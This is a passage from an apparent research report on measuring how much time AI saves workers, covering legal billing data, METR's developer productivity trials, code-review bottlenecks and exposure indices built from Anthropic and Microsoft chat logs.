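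How much time AI saves depends on the kind of help it gives. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) describes an experiment by Nielsen and colleagues in which 206 law students read legal complaints. When AI highlighted the important passages, the students took 30 per cent less time with no measured loss of quality, but AI summaries alone saved no time. In the paper's own randomised trial, which covered debt cases where the defendant had not responded, AI assistance made reviewers faster and more accurate.

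Drafting speed is a poor measure of the time a lawyer saves, because a lawyer still has to check what the AI produces. LawSites' *AI Tools Match or Exceed Human Lawyers in Contract Drafting Benchmark Study* (2025) reports that people took nearly 13 minutes per task and AI tools took seconds. Of the lawyers surveyed for the study, 35 per cent said easier checking would make them use AI more, and 21 per cent said better accuracy would. University of Minnesota Law School's *AI and the Future of Human Legal Reasoning* describes a trial in which students who began with strong analyses sometimes made them worse by adding AI's revisions.

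To see how much the 2017 judgement matters, suppose AI saves half the time in five categories: legal analysis, writing, drafting, due diligence and research. Together they take up 47.4 per cent of hours in the largest firms. If all the other savings stay the same, the total is

(0.474 × 0.50) + (0.041 × 0.85) + (0.037 × 0.19) + (0.446 × 0.05) = 30.1 per cent of hours

The 50 per cent figure is illustrative, not measured. Using the 30 per cent from the highlighting experiment instead would give a total of about 21 per cent.

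Changing the time shares has much less effect. The table also shows both calculations with the shares from smaller firms, and again without time data, counting each of the 13 categories equally.

| Weights | 2017 savings | 50% saving in five categories |
|---|---|---|
| Hours in the largest firms | 13.8% | 30.1% |
| Hours in smaller firms | 13.5% | 32.3% |
| All 13 categories equal | 16.5% | 29.5% |

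Someone with an accurate view of language models but no invoices would have come closer to the 30 per cent than Remus and Levy did with their detailed records. The invoices were still useful for testing the claim about document review, because they showed how small a part of lawyers' work document review was.

More recent evidence suggests that the 85 per cent saving for document review may have been too high. LawFuel's *From 40 Hours To 4* cites a case published by the software company Everlaw, in which three lawyers used AI to review 126,000 documents in 50 to 67 per cent less time. Software companies have reason to publish their best cases, so a typical saving may be smaller. But lowering the assumption from 85 to 50 per cent would take only 1.4 points off the total. The highlighting experiment contradicts LawFuel's claim that every credible study has found savings of at least 40 per cent.

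### Junior associates and partners

Associates are salaried lawyers, and partners share in the firm's profits. The invoices distinguish between partners, newer associates and more experienced associates. The last two rows of the table apply each set of savings to each group's own hours.

| Largest firms | Associates, up to 2 years | Associates, over 2 years | Partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document review | 8.5% | 4.5% | 1.1% |
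| Fact investigation | 13.9% | 9.2% | 6.7% |
| Legal analysis and strategy | 23.5% | 28.7% | 31.1% |
| Advising clients | 8.3% | 6.2% | 14.8% |
| Share of the firms' billed hours | 18% | 50% | 32% |
| Hours saved, 2017 savings | 16.7% | 14.0% | 12.1% |
| Hours saved, 50% in five categories | 31.0% | 30.8% | 28.4% |

Document review averages 4.1 per cent, but the figure is much higher for the newest associates than for partners. Under the 2017 assumptions, document review accounts for 7.2 of the 16.7 points saved for the newest associates but less than one point for partners. Remus and Levy still found no strong link between seniority and ease of automation, because junior lawyers also spend a lot of time on interviews and other work that computers did badly.

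With the higher savings, the difference between the groups nearly disappears, because partners bill more time to legal analysis than junior lawyers do. This estimate probably overstates the effect on partners. AI can do much more of a junior associate's memo on whether a rule applies than of a partner's decision on whether to settle a case, but the two may both be billed as "legal analysis."

Even if AI saved everyone the same share of hours, junior lawyers could bear most of the job losses, because a firm can hire fewer graduates without dismissing anyone. A 13.8 per cent fall in total hours equals 77 per cent of the hours the newest associates bill. If a firm made the whole cut at that level and more experienced lawyers took over the remaining junior work, it would need about three-quarters fewer new associates, although the forecast for lawyers as a whole would still be 13.8 per cent.

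### What invoices leave out

Clients' preferences affect how lawyers describe their work. The research director of a large firm told Remus and Levy that clients dislike paying for a lot of legal research, so a partner may move those hours to "legal analysis and strategy" or leave them off the bill. Research is therefore likely to take more than the recorded 0.5 per cent, and some of it is probably in the 28.5 per cent for analysis. A forecaster can't separate research from strategy in these records, which is a problem if AI is expected to save far more time on research.

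Junior lawyers' work is especially likely to be missing from billing records. In 2011, a fifth of corporate legal departments refused to let first- or second-year lawyers work on their cases, and firms generally do not bill all the hours that junior associates work. Billing records also leave out training. LawFuel's *Ropes & Gray Gives Juniors 400 Hours to Learn AI* (2026) describes one large American firm that is giving its junior lawyers time to learn AI tools. According to the Wisconsin Law Journal (2026), firms may not charge clients for learning to use AI unless the clients asked for those tools.

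The invoices came from law firms working for companies, so they exclude in-house lawyers, contract lawyers and lawyers who work alone. The last group made up about 40 per cent of practising lawyers in the US, and Remus and Levy accept that their estimate is too low if these lawyers do a lot of routine work. The estimate may be too high for public defenders, who represent people too poor to pay for a lawyer. In interviews for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice* (2025), many public defenders said legal research and writing were a relatively small part of their jobs.

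Remus and Levy could not study trends because Sky Analytics' clients changed from year to year. ComplexDiscovery's *One Benchmark, Three Directions* describes a larger resource now available, a database of more than $230 billion of invoices that the software company Wolters Kluwer uses to compare hourly rates while keeping the mix of clients constant. The same approach could show whether lawyers now bill fewer hours for drafting similar contracts. Researchers without access to private data could use fee applications from bankruptcy cases, which lawyers file publicly and courts approve, as the American Bankruptcy Institute's *AI-Powered Fee Examination in Bankruptcy* (2026) explains.

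### Billed hours since the arrival of AI

Law firms' total hours have not shown the steady fall that Remus and Levy calculated. Thomson Reuters' *2026 Report on the State of the US Legal Market*, based on 184 American firms, found that the average firm's billable hours grew by 1.9 per cent in 2025. Growth since the start of the 2010s has averaged 0.6 per cent. The forecast assumed a constant amount of legal work, so these figures do not contradict it. Thomson Reuters attributes much of the growth in 2025 to tariffs and changes in regulation, which led clients to seek legal advice.

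The number of lawyers rose by 2.9 per cent, faster than the hours billed, so the average lawyer billed about 1 per cent fewer hours. AI may have contributed, but hiring in expectation of more work would have the same effect.

AI can also save time without changing what clients are billed. Thomson Reuters reports that firms collect an average of 85.6 per cent of the value of associates' work, a share known as the realization rate. Suppose an associate works 2,000 hours and the firm writes off 288 of them. If AI removes 200 of the unpaid hours, the associate's work falls by 10 per cent but the client's bill does not change.

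In a survey by the Association of Corporate Counsel, which the JD Journal (2025) summarises, nearly 60 per cent of in-house lawyers had not yet seen a significant cost reduction from their outside firms' use of AI. Of those who saw some benefit, only 13 per cent reported fewer billable hours, while about 20 per cent reported faster work.

Some firms say they pass the savings on to clients. In Bloomberg Government's *AI, Billing Emerge as Crossroads for Texas Law Firms and Clients* (2026), two officials at Norton Rose Fulbright said the firm charges for hours worked, "not what it might have taken without AI". But a firm that saves time on one part of a case may spend it on another. Remus and Levy expected this in lawsuits, where each side has reason to use spare hours to surprise the other. They thought AI was more likely to reduce the demand for lawyers in routine work such as writing a will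 or registering a company.

Hourly billing still accounts for 90 per cent of legal spending, according to Thomson Reuters. If AI leads clients and firms to agree fixed fees instead, lawyers will have less reason to record their hours, and researchers could lose the data they need to measure AI's effect.

### Hiring of graduates and paralegals

The largest American firms have begun to hire fewer graduates. LawFuel's *BigLaw Is Hiring Engineers While Cutting Junior Lawyers* (2026) reports that firms with more than 500 lawyers hired 6,588 graduates from the class of 2025, 538 (7.5 per cent) fewer than the year before. According to Above the Law, this was the first decline since 2014.

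AI is unlikely to be the main cause, because large firms choose many of their future associates through summer programmes, about two years before graduation. According to ABA Journal's *Didn't get a summer associate offer*, the students firms recruited in 2024 would work for them in the summer of 2025 and graduate in 2026. On the same timetable, firms recruited much of the class of 2025 in 2023, the year GPT-4 came out. The class was also smaller than the one before, and *Employment for the Class of 2025* (2026), from the National Association for Law Placement (NALP), found that private practice took a larger share of graduates than a year earlier. Yona's *Go BigLaw or Go Home* reports that 92.8 per cent of the class found work, just below the record.

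The next class is likely to do worse at the largest firms. In the 2024 recruiting round, the median law office made six summer offers, the fewest since 1993. The ABA Journal attributes this to an uncertain economy and the surplus of lawyers that firms hired in 2021 and 2022. The Law School Admission Council (LSAC) lists the unknown effect of AI among firms' worries. That uncertainty gives firms a reason to hire cautiously even before AI has replaced any work.

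Firms also hire many experienced associates from competitors, but the practice is too old to be a sign of AI. SurePoint's *Law School to Law Firm* (2026) found that these recruits made up 51.4 per cent of new associates at the 200 largest firms in 2025. They also outnumbered graduates in five of the previous seven years.

Stronger evidence comes from firms that cite AI as the reason for hiring less. LawFuel's *MinterEllison Slashing Graduate Jobs* (2026) calls MinterEllison the first major Australian law firm to admit that AI is reducing its graduate hiring. *Because of AI* (Shafir, 2026), in the newspaper Globes, reported in December that half of Israel's large firms expected to cut trainee recruitment in March, by dozens of posts in total. Firms may prefer to blame AI rather than a shortage of clients, but these statements are about current hiring decisions, made when lawyers already had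 useful AI tools.

Paralegals may be losing more opportunities than lawyers, as McKinsey and the 47 per cent forecast would suggest. The Global Recruiter's *AI Reduces Entry-Level Legal Hiring* (2026) reports that paralegal vacancies have fallen by more than 60 per cent since 2023, while the number of qualified solicitors has kept growing. Vacancies can fall by a larger percentage than jobs. If a firm with 100 paralegals normally replaces 20 who leave each year, cutting recruitment by 60 per cent means hiring eight, and the firm ends the year with 88. If jobs elsewhere are scarce and only eight leave, the firm still has 100 paralegals after the same cut in recruitment.

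## Software developers: recorded work, reported work and finished output

Software developers score near the top of most exposure indices, and the platforms they use record in detail what they produce. Researchers can therefore compare the time developers spend on tasks, the time they believe AI saves them and the software they finish.

### What the records cover

A developer saves a set of changes to a program as a commit. The developer submits one or more commits in a pull request so that colleagues can review the changes before they become part of the program. A release is a version packaged for users. GitHub, the main platform for this work, stores a timestamp for each step.

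These records count events rather than hours. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) used them to follow developers at a software company and found that the average developer had recorded activity on 14 or 15 days a month. A month has about 21 working days, so six or seven had no recorded activity. On those days the developers may have been in meetings, designing features, training colleagues or on holiday.

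Screen recordings can show how many minutes developers spend on an activity. METR, a research group that tests AI systems, has recorded developers only during selected coding tasks, which leaves out meetings, design discussions and the review of other people's code. Neither the company's logs nor METR's recordings show how a developer's whole week divides between coding, review and meetings.

### A trial with and without AI

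METR's best-known study took place between February and June 2025. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for five years on average. The trial had four steps:

1. Developers listed real tasks from their projects, such as fixing a bug, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI.
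2. For nearly all the tasks, a simulated coin flip decided whether the developer could use AI.
3. Developers did the work, usually while recording their screens, and noted how long it took, including any changes a reviewer asked for.
4. The researchers compared times for the 136 tasks with AI allowed and the 110 without, adjusting for the forecast difficulty.

Tasks took 19 per cent longer when developers could use AI, with a confidence interval of 2 to 39 per cent. Before the work, the developers expected AI to cut the time by 24 per cent. Afterwards, they still believed it had cut the time by 20 per cent. Economics experts had forecast a saving of 39 per cent, and machine learning experts 38 per cent.

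The measured slowdown is out of date, because the developers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which much stronger models have since replaced. The projects were also large, averaging more than a million lines of code. The result was uncertain even for early 2025. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study* reanalysed it, allowed for how much results usually vary between trials, and put the probability of a slowdown at 66 to 79 per cent.

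Researchers labelled 143 hours of video of developers at work, in steps of about ten seconds. They kept 84 hours after removing faulty recordings, tasks in which developers broke the rules, and tasks whose logged time differed from the recording by more than 20 per cent. With AI allowed, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information. They spent about 9 per cent of their time reviewing and correcting the AI's output, 4 per cent waiting for it, and some writing instructions for it. They were also idle slightly more often.

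### Why developers misjudge the saving

The developers were good at judging which tasks would take longest. Their forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, both with and without AI. They misjudged the difference AI made, which nobody can observe for a single task.

Suppose a task takes 100 minutes without AI and therefore 119 with it. A developer who finishes in 119 minutes and believes that AI saved 20 per cent must think the task would otherwise have taken 119 / 0.8, or about 149 minutes. The developer may know how long the work took and still be wrong about the saving, because the 149 minutes is only an estimate. Some developers also said that working with AI took less effort, and they may have mistaken this for speed, as doctors who use AI scribes may do.

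Reported savings have since grown. In METR's *Measuring the Self-Reported Impact of Early-2026 AI on Technical Worker Productivity* (2026), 349 technical workers reported a median threefold increase in speed, equivalent to a 67 per cent cut in time. They reported a smaller increase in the value of their work, between 1.4 and two times. Looking back to March 2025, they estimated that AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of value, and METR suspects that they had the earlier trial in mind.

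Speed and value can differ because AI changes which tasks people choose to do. Suppose a developer uses AI to build an internal dashboard in one hour that would have taken ten by hand. If the developer would never have built it without AI, the dashboard saves none of the hours the job used to take. The developer can accurately report a tenfold speed-up on the dashboard, but a forecaster who applies that figure to the old working week will greatly overestimate the time AI saves.

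### Later measurements

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten developers from the first trial took 18 per cent less time with AI, with a margin of error from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more. The 47 new recruits took 4 per cent less, with a margin from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more. Both margins include no change.

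METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, though lower pay ($50 an hour instead of $150) also discouraged them. Between 30 and 50 per cent of participants said they had held back some tasks because they might have to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it.

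If developers withhold a few tasks from a trial, the trial can miss almost all the time AI saves. Suppose a developer has ten tasks. Seven take two hours each with or without AI, and the other three take two hours each with AI and 20 without. All ten take 20 hours with AI and 74 without, a saving of 73 per cent. If the developer submits only the first seven, the trial will show no saving.

Newer tools also make working time harder to record. A developer may start an AI agent on one task and work on another while it runs, so two tasks occupy the same hour.

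Developers seem partly able to tell where AI will help, even though those in the first trial greatly overestimated how much it would. TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, reanalysed the data and found a speed-up of 6 per cent overall, but 12 per cent on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially.

One way around the selection problem is to give everyone the same task. METR's pilot *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) gave participants eight hours to speed up a program for training AI models, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. Nobody worked without AI, so the pilot doesn't measure the total time AI saves. But it shows that a measured saving can quickly become outdated, since replacing one 2026 model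 with another nearly doubled people's speed on this task.

### A company that doubled its pull requests

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its developers to use AI to double their pull requests within a year. He and colleagues obtained records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, the average active developer produced 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025.

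AI probably caused much of the increase, but the records do not show exactly how much. The researchers compared the change in each developer's output after adopting AI with the change among colleagues whose use of AI stayed the same. By this estimate, AI multiplied output by about 1.5. The rest of the increase occurred across all developers at once in early 2026 and could have come from AI or something else.

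People do not seem to have split their work into smaller pieces, although a target like this tempts them to, since the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 changed lines. Extra working days account for at most a fifth of the gain. Adopting AI raised output by about 44 per cent in projects started since 2022, but by only 12 per cent, which is within the margin of error, in older ones. This fits the slowdown METR found on mature projects.

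Reviewers had trouble keeping up. The company's total number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times, which doubled the load on each reviewer. The company responded mainly by using AI to review code.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An AI review | 19% | 84% |

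Human review increased even though the percentages fell. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, the company later had 310. People reviewed 89 of the original 100 and commented on about 39. Of the 310, they reviewed about 211 and commented on about 65. There were 1.5 times as many reviewers by then, so the number of pull requests with comments rose by only about 11 per cent per reviewer. Reviewers seem to have been close to the limit of what they could examine carefully, and they approved much of the extra work without comment.

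The logs do not record how long anyone spent reviewing. People's total reviewing time more than doubled if each review took as long as before, but it may have grown much less if silent approvals took only seconds.

### From code to releases

Developers can open more pull requests without delivering more software to users. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub through each stage of production. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with someone who had been similarly active exactly a year earlier. The one-year gap avoids comparing AI users with people who might be using AI privately.

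They studied three kinds of tool. Autocomplete suggests code as the developer types, an interactive agent edits files while the developer supervises, and an autonomous agent works alone and returns a pull request. The table gives the additional effect of each, 21 to 30 weeks after adoption.

| Outcome | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% | +658% |
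| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | Not estimated |

Adding up each row gives the study's main results of about 180 per cent more commits, 50 per cent more projects and 30 per cent more releases. Developers might adopt new tools when they are about to be busy, so the researchers ran the same test on a paid GitHub subscription without AI features. That subscription had no lasting effect on commits.

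Some of the drop from code to releases may come from the measures themselves. AI tends to write longer code, so lines of code overstate the work done. Autonomous agents cannot publish releases, and the researchers count their effect on releases as zero. But an agent's work may help a person publish sooner, so the true effect on releases could be more than 30 per cent. The study also covers only public projects, while much commercial software is private.

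Demirer and colleagues looked at finished software in four marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores. The number of new apps has risen in most of them since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months has not risen in any. The additional apps may be poor, or users may need longer to find them.

### The bottleneck argument

A bottleneck would explain why so much extra code leads to so few extra releases. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) models a job as a set of interdependent tasks whose qualities multiply, so one badly done task lowers the quality of the whole product. The title refers to the rubber O-ring whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, gives the example of a programmer whose code only partly works.

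In Gans and Goldfarb's model, when a machine takes over one task, the worker spends the same total hours on the remaining ones. Those tasks then limit the quantity and quality of the worker's output. They conclude that indices that add up task scores will overstate displacement when tasks depend on one another, and that pay can rise because the remaining human work becomes more valuable.

The argument also means that time shares measured before people adopt AI go out of date. Suppose a team has 40 hours to write and review changes to a program, and each change takes three hours to write and one to review.

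| Situation | Coding per change | Review per change | Changes in 40 hours | Share of time on review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 3 hours | 1 hour | 10 | 25% |
| AI halves coding time | 1.5 hours | 1 hour | 16 | 40% |
| AI cuts coding time by 90% | 0.3 hours | 1 hour | 31 | 77% |
| Coding takes no time | 0 | 1 hour | 40 | 100% |
| AI halves both | 1.5 hours | 0.5 hours | 20 | 25% |

Once AI has halved coding time, review takes up 40 per cent of the hours. A new tool that halves review time would then save 20 per cent of the team's time, but a forecaster using the original 25 per cent share would predict only 12.5 per cent. The same forecaster would overestimate the time saved by any further improvement in coding.

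The example assumes that anyone can switch from coding to review. If only one senior colleague may approve changes and has ten hours a week to do it, the team can finish ten changes a week, however fast the others write code. The company that He and colleagues studied falls between these two cases because it found more reviewers, but not enough.

A bottleneck alone does not protect jobs. If the employer needs only ten changes, halving coding time cuts the work from 40 hours to 25, the same 37.5 per cent reduction calculated from the original time shares. The employer could then cut staff. Gans and Goldfarb's conclusion holds if the employer would rather have more or better software than a smaller team.

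Demirer and colleagues estimated how tight the bottleneck is. Their measure, the elasticity of substitution, shows how well extra output from one stage can make up for a shortage of human work at the next. At zero it can't do so at all, and above 1 it largely can. Their estimate is 0.25, which implies

output at the next stage = [*θ* × *A*^(−3) + (1 − *θ*)]^(−1/3)

Here *A* is the factor by which output at the earlier stage grows, while the amount of human work at the next stage stays the same. The result is also a factor, so 1.2 means a rise of 20 per cent. *θ* is roughly the percentage by which the next stage's output would rise if the earlier stage produced 1 per cent more. With an illustrative *θ* of 0.5, twice as much code raises the next stage's output by 21 per cent and ten times as much raises it by 26 per cent. An unlimited amount would raise it only slightly more. In practice, developers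 can move some of their time to the next stage, which raises the limit.

### When agents review and test the code

AI agents now do some of the review and testing as well, which could ease the bottleneck. In the example, halving both coding and review time doubles the team's output and returns review to 25 per cent of the team's hours.

At the company with the doubled target, AI was already reviewing 84 per cent of pull requests by April 2026, and late in the study the company began approving some of them automatically. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change did not increase. Some companies go further. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) quotes the rule "Code must not be reviewed by humans", which the company StrongDM gives its agents.

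There is also some evidence that automation spreads from one step to the next. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, found that people are more likely to give AI a step if AI already does the one next to it. If an agent writes code, tests it and fixes the errors, a person may need to check only the final result. People use AI less when the steps it can do are scattered through a job. A bottleneck next to an automated task may therefore not last long.

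However, skipping human review is not the same as automating it at equal quality. He and colleagues had no data on security incidents or on how hard the code will be to maintain, and such problems may take years to appear. Human review also caused delays. AI-written pull requests took about 20 per cent longer to get from first human review to approval than similar ones written without AI.

Poor code can also create work for other people. Scientific American reports that some engineers have to help colleagues finish incomplete AI-written software, and that low-quality AI submissions take up the time of maintainers of some open-source projects. A measure of the time the original author saved would miss this work.

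Some of the strongest evidence against a lasting bottleneck comes from Anthropic. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks. METR tentatively attributed 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI, and found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method. Outsiders can't fully check it because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Tasks with clear answers are also the easiest for software to check without a person, so the bottleneck is likely to be tighter in work where people disagree about what a good result looks like.

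## Records of AI use as a check on exposure scores

Few professions leave records as detailed as those of software developers. For most jobs, the largest body of evidence on how people use AI is AI companies' chat logs. If people mainly use AI for tasks with high exposure scores, the scores pass a basic test. To run that test, researchers must match conversations to O*NET's descriptions of work, which Anthropic and Microsoft do differently.

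### How Anthropic scores a task

In *Labor Market Impacts of AI* (2026), Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory of Anthropic used work-related conversations with Claude and traffic from the company's API, the connection through which other software sends requests to the model. A classifier assigns each conversation to one O*NET task. The task then receives a score called penetration:

penetration = (1 if the task has at least 100 observations, otherwise 0) × (1 if its 2023 benchmark score is at least 0.5, otherwise 0) × automation factor

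automation factor = 0.5 + 0.5 × (automated chats + API requests) / (all work chats + API requests)

A chat is automated if the user hands the task over to Claude, and augmentative if they work on it together. Suppose a task has 300 work chats, 120 of them automated, and 100 API requests. The automated chats and API requests make up 220 of the 400 observations, so the automation factor is 0.5 + 0.5 × 220/400, or 0.775. If the task had only 90 observations in total, it would score zero.

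An occupation's score is the average over its tasks, weighted by estimated working time. Computer programmers score highest, at 75 per cent, and data entry keyers score 67 per cent. About 30 per cent of workers, including cooks and lifeguards, are in occupations that score zero. Computer and mathematical occupations as a group score 33 per cent, while the benchmark implies that AI could speed up 94 per cent of their work.

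These percentages can overstate or understate how much an occupation uses Claude. A task counts once it reaches about 0.0025 per cent of traffic, whether one programmer in a hundred uses Claude for it or all of them do, so 75 per cent does not mean that Claude does three-quarters of programmers' work. Augmentative use gets only half weight, so if everyone in an occupation used Claude for every task but always worked alongside it, the occupation would score 50 per cent.

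The benchmark condition makes it partly circular to test the benchmark with this measure. A task that the 2023 raters considered unexposed scores zero however often people use Claude for it, so the measure cannot show that the benchmark missed a task people use AI for. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (2026), a study of exposure and working conditions, concludes that a score built partly from theoretical exposure cannot be independent evidence of adoption.

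The condition may not exclude much, since Anthropic found that tasks with a benchmark score of zero account for only 3 per cent of Claude use. But a task needs only 0.0025 per cent of traffic to count, so up to 1,200 excluded tasks could meet the threshold (3 / 0.0025). By comparison, 1,354 tasks have a positive score. The actual number of excluded tasks is probably much smaller, because use tends to concentrate on a few tasks, but it can't be worked out from the penetration scores.

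### How Microsoft scores an occupation

Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), in *Working with AI*, used no such filter. Their main sample was about 100,000 American conversations with Bing Copilot, Microsoft's free chatbot, from January to September 2024. They matched these to 332 work activities, which are broader than O*NET's tasks and recur across occupations:

1. GPT-4o, a model from OpenAI, reads the conversation and separately summarises the user's goal and the AI's action. If someone asks how to fix a printer, the goal is to repair equipment and the AI's action is to give instructions.
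2. A program ranks the 332 activities by how close they are in meaning to each summary.
3. GPT-4o goes down the ranking, 20 activities at a time, and decides which ones match. A typical conversation matches about three activities as goals and six as AI actions.

The occupation's score is

applicability = sum over activities of (weight × coverage × completion rate × scope)

The weight comes from O*NET's ratings. Coverage is 1 if the activity makes up at least 0.05 per cent of use, and otherwise 0. The completion rate is the share of conversations in which the AI finished what the user wanted. Scope is the share of conversations in which the AI could help with at least a moderate part of the activity. A covered activity with a weight of 0.2, a completion rate of 0.8 and a scope of 0.5 adds 0.08 to the score. Tomlinson and colleagues calculate one score for goals and one for AI actions, then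 average the two.

Even people disagree about the matching. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, human annotators scored about 0.51 with each other and about 0.40 with the program. A match also does not show that the user was at work.

Microsoft's score correlates at 0.73 with the benchmark across occupations, so each accounts for about half the variation in the other. This is better evidence for the benchmark than the benchmark's overlap with Claude use, although the two scores are not fully independent. Both use O*NET's ratings as weights, and closely related OpenAI models judged the benchmark's tasks and Microsoft's conversations.

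### Does the benchmark predict use?

Mouchel and colleagues tested the benchmark against Claude use and built an alternative. Seven open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, rated all 18,796 O*NET tasks under the updated 2026 rubric. In one version, the models received only the task and a description of the occupation. In the other, each model also received up to five passages from a collection of news articles and research abstracts, and six facts about working conditions in the occupation. It then had to split the task into two to five parts and rate the whole task by the part that takes most of the time.

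The researchers combined the seven ratings in two ways, by simple average and by calibration, which chose weights that brought the weighted average as close as possible to Claude penetration. Only 7.6 per cent of tasks had any penetration, so calibration favours models that give low scores. On a task with no penetration, a score of 0.5 adds a squared error of 0.25, while a score of 0 adds none. Qwen3, the model with the lowest average score, received 51 per cent of the weight, and two other models received none.

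The test is how well each score separates used tasks from unused ones. The usual measure is the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a random used task has a higher score than a random unused one, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Scores | AUC, all test tasks | AUC, tasks the benchmark rates feasible |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 benchmark | 0.766 | 0.543 |
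| Seven models, simple average | 0.813 | 0.653 |
| Seven models, calibrated | 0.821 | 0.670 |
| Seven models with evidence, simple average | 0.797 | 0.642 |
| Seven models with evidence, calibrated | 0.791 | 0.642 |

The benchmark's 0.766 looks respectable, but Anthropic's filter produces most of it. Of the 3,391 test tasks, 257 had recorded use and 3,134 did not. The benchmark score was zero for 1,528 of the unused tasks, and under the filter every used task must score higher than those. The benchmark therefore wins 49 per cent of the comparisons automatically. In the other 51 per cent, where both tasks are feasible, its AUC is 0.543:

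(0.49 × 1) + (0.51 × 0.543) = 0.77

A coin toss between the feasible tasks would have brought the total to 0.74.

The benchmark divides feasible tasks into only two groups. Tasks that a chat tool could speed up alone get a full score, and those that need added software or images get half credit. This distinction is only weakly related to what people use Claude for. In Mouchel and colleagues' data, about 19 per cent of tasks with a full score show recorded use, compared with about 15 per cent of those with half credit.

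The new scores do better partly because they take many values and so produce fewer ties, but they still reach 0.60 to 0.64 among feasible tasks when rounded to the benchmark's three values. Even 0.67 means the score puts the wrong task first in a third of comparisons.

Adding evidence did not improve the ranking. It mainly lowered the scores, cutting the number of American workers in occupations scored above 0.5 from 69.0 million to 39.0 million before calibration. The improvement over the benchmark must therefore come from the newer models, the updated rubric or averaging seven ratings, and the study cannot separate their effects.

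Another test used no Claude data. It measured how well the scores separated tasks that Tomlinson and colleagues had classified as physical or non-physical. The new scores had an AUC of 0.87 to 0.92, compared with 0.82 for the benchmark. This confirms that the gain does not come only from fitting one company's users, although separating physical from non-physical tasks is easier than predicting which desk work people give to AI.

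Calibration also has the drawback of lowering exposure by the largest proportion in occupations where few of Claude's users work, because those users do mostly knowledge work. It cuts average exposure by about a third for the lowest-paid fifth of workers and by 15 per cent for the highest-paid fifth. Mouchel and colleagues recommend the uncalibrated scores for describing what AI can do rather than who has adopted it.

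### The credit for software that does not exist yet

The new ratings differ from the benchmark mostly on whether additional software or image tools would make a task faster. The benchmark places 41 per cent of tasks in that group. When given evidence, the seven models place only 12 to 24 per cent there, and most of them rate more tasks as directly exposed than the benchmark does.

The integration credit decides how much these tasks count. Suppose that tasks a chat tool can speed up alone fill 20 per cent of an occupation's time and tasks that need added software fill 50 per cent:

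exposure = 0.20 + 0.50 × credit

With a credit of 0.5, the occupation's exposure is 0.45, which is below a cut-off of 0.5. With any credit above 0.6, its exposure exceeds the cut-off, and everyone who works in it is counted as highly exposed.

Mouchel and colleagues recalculated the number of workers in occupations with exposure above 0.5 for the whole United States. The table shows the results in millions. Both versions of the new index use the evidence.

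| Credit | 2023 benchmark | New index, simple average | New index, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5 | 13.9 | 8.6 |
| 0.25 | 10.5 | 23.9 | 16.8 |
| 0.5 | 36.2 | 39.0 | 30.1 |
| 0.75 | 61.5 | 46.0 | 38.0 |
| 1 | 74.1 | 48.7 | 45.0 |

The benchmark's count of highly exposed workers ranges from 4 to 57 per cent of the workforce depending on how much credit indirect exposure receives, even though the ratings of individual tasks stay the same. If only direct exposure counts, the calibrated index has 3.1 million more highly exposed workers than the benchmark, but with full credit for indirect exposure it has 29.1 million fewer.

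The right credit depends on what the forecast is for. It is 0 for an employer who wants to know how much time staff could save with the tools they already have, and 1 for someone who wants to know the most time AI could save once developers have built all the software. Better records of working time would not help a forecaster choose the credit. Observers can establish that documentation takes 23 per cent of a doctor's hours, but that figure is the same whether the credit is 0, 0.5 or 1.

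A forecast for a particular year lies in between, and there the credit represents how much of the missing software people will be using by then, which researchers can measure only once the year arrives. When GPT-4 rated the tasks in 2023, hardly any doctor had an AI scribe. Many now do, so researchers can replace the credit for note-taking with the saving measured in trials, which is much smaller than half.

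Choosing the credit that best fits observed use does not work well either. The calibrated index correlates with Anthropic's occupation scores at 0.689 when the credit is 0 and at 0.651 when it is 1. That small difference is a weak basis for choosing between estimates of 8.6 million and 45.0 million workers, and it reflects what people do with Claude now, not what they could do with future software.

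### Different models, different scores

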